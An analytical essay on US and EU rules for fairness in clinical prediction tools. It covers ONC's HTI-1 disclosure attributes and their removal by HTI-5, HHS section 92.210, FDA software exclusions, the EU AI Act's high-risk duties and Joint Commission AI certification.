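Many vendors will give hospitals the information needed for an audit only if a contract or law requires it. Rules in the United States and Europe show how far governments have turned the fairness principle into checkable duties. The most detailed American disclosure duty ends in December 2026, and most of the remaining duties fall on hospitals.

### The 31 attributes

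The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme for electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's record-sharing programmes, so a vendor without it would struggle to sell to them. ONC issued the HTI-1 rule to improve "algorithm transparency" (ONC, 2024). The rule took effect in February 2024, and vendors had until the end of that year to meet a new standard for decision support if they wanted to keep their basic certification (ASTP/ONC, 2025).

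The standard's definition, quoted in DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), includes any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. It applies regardless of risk level, so it covers a model that predicts missed appointments as well as a sepsis alarm.

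The hospital's users had to be able to see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that a vendor supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says these had to be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. Eight of the 31 mention fairness or bias, and several others are relevant.

| Subject | What the vendor had to describe |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The patients the tool is for, and those for whom staff should be cautious about using it |
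| Inputs | Whether it uses race, ethnicity, language, sex, date of birth, sexual orientation, gender identity, social circumstances or health assessments |
| Training data | How well the data represent patients on these characteristics |
| Development | How the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| Outside testing | Where someone else's data were used to assess fairness, and whom those data represent |
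| Results | Measures of fairness in data from the original source and in outside data |
| Maintenance | How often the developer checks fairness, the results in local data, and how often it corrects problems |

This is more than most voluntary model cards require, and it applied to commercial products that outside researchers can rarely examine. But the rule did not specify a fairness metric or a maximum acceptable gap, so a vendor could choose a metric that favoured its product, just as it can on a voluntary card.

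The rule also let vendors state that some information was unavailable, including outside testing and fairness in outside or local data. A vendor that had tested its model only on data from the original source could therefore comply by saying so. Buyers can still use that disclosure to ask for a test or a lower price.

Vendors also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the tools they supplied, including risks to fairness, and publish a summary of how they did so.

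### What HTI-5 removes

ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, says the government published the rule on 28 October and it takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that start on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the rule's main effective date for the decision-support change, and Nonalgorithmic also gives 28 December for it. Hospitals can still save a copy of each tool's attributes before 28 December.

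According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, vendors no longer have to display the attributes, manage the risks of predictive tools under the certification programme, or keep their risk practices and attribute information up to date.

The rule is milder than the proposal in other respects. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. The decision-support criterion is one of the seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that, under the proposal, certified software would still have to support predictive tools. The software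 must be able to run a sepsis model, for example, but its vendor need not tell the hospital how well the model works for women.

ASTP/ONC also proposed to stop requiring certified software to record sexual orientation, gender identity and pronouns. Auditors need these fields, because without them a hospital cannot test a model for the patients concerned. ASTP/ONC had already said that it would not act against products that lacked the fields. The final rule has no section on the proposed change.

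### The agency's reasons

The stated general aims of ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), are to reduce the burden on developers, promote innovation and give hospitals more choice through competition. On model cards, Reed Smith reports that the proposed rule cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

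The point about clinicians is probably right. A nurse answering an alarm has no time to read about the training data of the model behind it. But a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the actual readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. A purchasing committee can take weeks to decide and needs the information before any nurse sees the tool. ONC could have addressed both points by dropping the requirement to show the attributes to clinicians but keeping a duty to give them to buyers.

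Neither side has good evidence about what committees did with the cards. The objection would have been much stronger with proof that committees had rejected tools because of the cards.

The cost figures are also inconclusive. Pennic reports savings of $108.1 million a year, which have a present value of $1.55 billion if they continue forever and are discounted at 7%. This estimate covers the whole rule, much of which concerns data exchange, so it is weak evidence of what the model cards cost. It also doesn't show how much hospitals will spend to get the same information by contract.

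The reliance on other regulators is the weakest of the three reasons. Many decision-support tools are not reviewed by the FDA. The nondiscrimination rule also requires hospitals to know which of their tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and the attributes gave them that information.

### Section 92.210, clause by clause

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every American hospital. HHS issued detailed regulations under it in 2024, and section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations deals with "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, from a kidney equation on a printed card to a neural network.

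The section has three paragraphs:

- **Paragraph (a), the prohibition.** A hospital must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of these tools. This has applied since July 2024.
- **Paragraph (b), identification.** The hospital has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics. This has applied since May 2025.
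- **Paragraph (c), mitigation.** For each tool it identifies, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it. This also began in May 2025.

The duty falls on the hospital even if a vendor built the tool. A hospital that asks its vendor for a list of inputs and gets no answer has made an effort, but whether that effort is reasonable may depend on what else the hospital could have done. When HHS issued the regulation, it said it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. The disclosure factor will favour hospitals less often once vendors can stop disclosing.

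The word "ongoing" in paragraph (b) matters because a vendor can add an input in an update. A hospital that made its list in May 2025 and never reviewed it would have trouble defending it.

The regulation does not define mitigation. A hospital might change a threshold, retrain staff, restrict the tool to some patients or stop using it. The regulation does not require hospitals to measure sensitivity by group, although it would be hard to show that the risk had fallen without doing so. It does not require a written record either, but a hospital under investigation would want one listing each tool, its protected inputs, the tests carried out and the decision.

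The same regulations partly settle who should be responsible. A hospital with 15 or more employees must appoint a coordinator for its duties under Section 1557. The coordinator could sign the list of tools and make sure that someone with statistical training has checked the results.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck out provisions of the regulations to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register. The notice does not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions, and it states that the rest of the rule remains in force. Hospitals must therefore still look for tools that use sex as an input, but HHS can no longer treat a model's poor performance for transgender patients as sex discrimination on the basis of gender identity.

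### Models that use only proxies

Paragraph (b) refers to inputs that "measure" a protected characteristic. A postcode may predict race quite well, but in ordinary language it measures where someone lives. On the natural reading, the duty to identify tools would not cover a model that used only postcodes, past spending and laboratory results. The duty to mitigate would not cover it either, because that duty applies only to identified tools.

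The MELD liver score is a real example. The original version used three blood tests and no protected characteristic, so paragraph (b) would not have covered it, even though it disadvantaged women. A later version adds points for female sex to correct this, which brings it under paragraph (b). The wording therefore subjects the fairer version to more scrutiny.

Few models are this free of protected inputs. The health-cost algorithm ignored race but used age and sex, so a hospital using it today would have to identify it. Paragraph (c) would then require the hospital to reduce "the risk of discrimination" from the tool's use, and that phrase is not limited to the characteristics the tool uses as inputs. A regulator could reasonably argue that the hospital must therefore consider race as well. The hospital could reply that it need only address the risk from the age and sex inputs, which is a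 less natural reading but not an absurd one.

The race-free kidney equation raises the same question. It uses age and sex, and its errors still differ by race. If paragraph (c) covers race here, hospitals should at least consider offering the cystatin C test.

Language models are another awkward case because a chatbot that reads a patient's notes has no list of variables, but the notes nearly always give age and sex and often mention disability. The safest course is to treat such tools as covered and run identity-swap tests on them.

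Even when paragraphs (b) and (c) do not cover a tool, the prohibition in paragraph (a) still applies. What it prohibits depends on what counts as discrimination, for which there are two main legal theories. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. The health-cost algorithm fits the second theory much better, since there is no sign that anyone chose the cost label to disadvantage Black patients.

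HHS has abandoned disparate impact under Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains. Because Section 1557 takes its prohibition on racial discrimination from Title VI, the change makes it harder to argue that a racial gap produced entirely by proxies is illegal, although it does not repeal section 92.210. Private lawsuits are unlikely to replace federal enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations.

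A patient could still argue that a hospital is discriminating deliberately if it knows about a gap between groups and keeps using the model. But courts usually ask whether someone acted because of the effect on a group, and knowing about the effect is not enough.

### Enforcement

There seems to be no public case of HHS penalising a hospital under section 92.210 for using a biased prediction model. This may be partly because the identification duty is recent and patients rarely know that a model affected their care. Without such a case, nobody can say with confidence what "reasonable efforts" requires.

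HHS does enforce Section 1557 in other areas. HHS (2026) announced in September that its civil rights office had found violations of Section 1557 and Title VI in admissions at Duke University's medical school. That case has no direct bearing on clinical tools.

It may still influence how hospitals correct their models. Some corrections tested by researchers, such as separate thresholds for each racial group, use race explicitly. A hospital's lawyers may now consider such a correction riskier than leaving an unexamined proxy in place, even if the correction would help the patients whom the model serves worst. Changing a faulty label, as in the health-cost case, avoids this problem because the new model need not use race. Testing results by race is also different from using race to make decisions, and section 92.210 gives hospitals a good reason to test.

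Nonalgorithmic uses Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, as an example of what government checking can reveal. Through a lawsuit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records showing that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

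Those figures are not broken down by race, sex or age, so they don't show whether the AI was unfair to any group. An auditor could find out by combining the same records with the patients' characteristics. It took a lawsuit to make the results public, which also shows the limits of checking in private.

### Which software the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be one. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices usually need its permission before they sell them. Since 2016, however, federal law has excluded decision-support software that meets four conditions:

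- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition and is a device. A program that suggests a drug, cites the guideline and lists the patient's relevant results may meet all four. An opaque alarm should fail the last condition, especially if staff have only minutes to respond. The FDA took roughly this view of time-critical alarms in its 2022 guidance. In January 2026 it relaxed its approach to some other tools, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

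The fourth condition is a poor safeguard against unfairness. A doctor can review the reasons for one recommendation and agree with it, but a gap between groups appears only across many patients. Also, when a model misses a patient, the doctor usually has no recommendation to review.

The law separately excludes software for administrative support. Its examples include population health management and analysing past insurance claims to predict future use of services, which describes the health-cost algorithm almost exactly. That algorithm, the best-documented case of racial bias in a health algorithm, would therefore probably fall outside FDA review, and from 28 December it would have no certification label either. Nonalgorithmic notes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left for such tools.

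The FDA has asked for subgroup evidence for the software it does review. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers use test data that represent the intended patients, report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and give the uncertainty of the results. It also recommends managing bias throughout a product's life. Guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind manufacturers, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions and delays.

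The FDA clears most AI devices by comparing them with a similar product already on the market. If nobody tested the older product by subgroup, equivalence to it is weak evidence that the new device is fair. The public summary of a clearance also does not have to include subgroup results, so a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer for figures that the agency has already seen.

The FDA's treatment of pulse oximeters, which are less accurate on darker skin, shows that a regulator can be more specific. Another draft from January 2025 recommends testing them on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and proposes a maximum difference in error between groups. The general principles and reporting standards leave out this kind of limit. Such a limit is easier to set for oximeters, because a blood sample gives the true oxygen level and every oximeter measures the same thing. Regulators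 could still start with common clinical models that have a clear outcome, such as death within 30 days of surgery.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, because device law exempts only the lowest-risk products from outside assessment.

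Developers of high-risk systems must document where their training and test data came from, how the developers labelled them, and what they assume the data measure. They must examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent or reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting where it will be used.

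The duty to state what the data measure is especially useful. It would require the developer of a tool like the health-cost algorithm to state that the tool used cost to measure need, and an assessor could object. The Bern team would have to explain why a blood pressure limit of 65 mmHg indicated circulatory failure in neurological patients. By contrast, a tool's inputs trigger Section 92.210, which does not mention the tool's label.

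The instructions for use must give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A developer could try to use those two words to avoid reporting results for some groups, much as an author can use "key subgroups" in a reporting checklist. The Act does not set a fairness metric or a maximum gap. Technical standards may add detail, and delays in writing them were a main reason for postponing the duties.

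The Act lets developers process ethnic data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This addresses their frequent objection that they cannot test for racial bias because privacy law restricts the use of such data, but it does not help if nobody recorded the patients' ethnicity.

The duties for high-risk systems have yet to begin. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved their start to two dates:

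| Start date | Systems covered | Examples in healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses that the Act lists as high-risk | Emergency patient triage; deciding who is eligible for public healthcare |
| 2 August 2028 | Products already subject to EU safety law | Medical devices, including most diagnostic software |

The later date therefore applies to most clinical prediction models. Software that sorts emergency patients may be both a listed use and a medical device, so its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to launch before then and to be cautious about later updates.

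Hospitals will also have to monitor high-risk systems, report serious problems, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many fairness audits. The UC Davis team, for example, compared predictions with the next 12 months of hospital visits, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not repeat the comparison. Hospitals should keep the model's scores until the outcomes are known, where privacy law allows.

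Public hospitals must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain systems. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected and the harms they might suffer. This duty applies to the listed uses but not to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A public hospital would therefore need an assessment for an emergency triage system but not for a model that detects cancer on X-rays.

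Regulators can fine a company that breaks the high-risk rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is a much clearer threat than a requirement to make "reasonable efforts", but regulators cannot impose these fines on the developers of most clinical models until August 2028.

### The Joint Commission's certification

American hospitals may respond sooner to the Joint Commission, their main accreditor. In September 2025, it and CHAI, the coalition behind the Applied Model Card, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. One of its seven elements is risk and bias assessment. Under this element, hospitals should find out about a tool's known biases, whether its developer tested it on patients like theirs, and how it performs locally. Other elements cover governance, monitoring after launch and staff training.

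The two organisations said that a voluntary certification would follow, and the Joint Commission launched one in June 2026. This kind of certification examines how an organisation manages its AI. A reviewer can check that the hospital has a policy on bias, that somebody is responsible for it, and that the required assessments exist. These checks would be an improvement at many hospitals, but they are not the same as recalculating a particular alarm's sensitivity in women and men. A hospital could follow its policy and still accept a 20-point gap in sensitivity, because the guidance sets no maximum.

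The certification would be more informative if reviewers picked two or three models at random and asked the hospital for each model's threshold, its subgroup counts and the name of the person who accepted the result. A hospital that could not produce these within a day or so probably doesn't have a working process, regardless of its written policy.

The Joint Commission normally tells the public which organisations hold a certification but keeps its reviewers' detailed findings confidential. If it does the same here, a patient could learn that a hospital is certified but not which models it uses or how they perform for people like her. Other hospitals considering the same product would not see the subgroup results either.

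The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety incidents voluntarily and without identifying themselves, for example through patient safety organisations, whose records federal law protects from disclosure. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, and many hospitals could learn from the reports that an alarm fails in one group of patients. The reports would be less useful if they omitted the product's name and version along with the hospital's name.

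Hospitals do not need the AI certification to receive Medicare payment, whereas most use accreditation to qualify for it. The first to apply for certification will therefore probably be hospitals that already check their models. The Joint Commission could reach the rest by requiring hospitals to list their predictive tools, with subgroup results for each, as part of ordinary accreditation.
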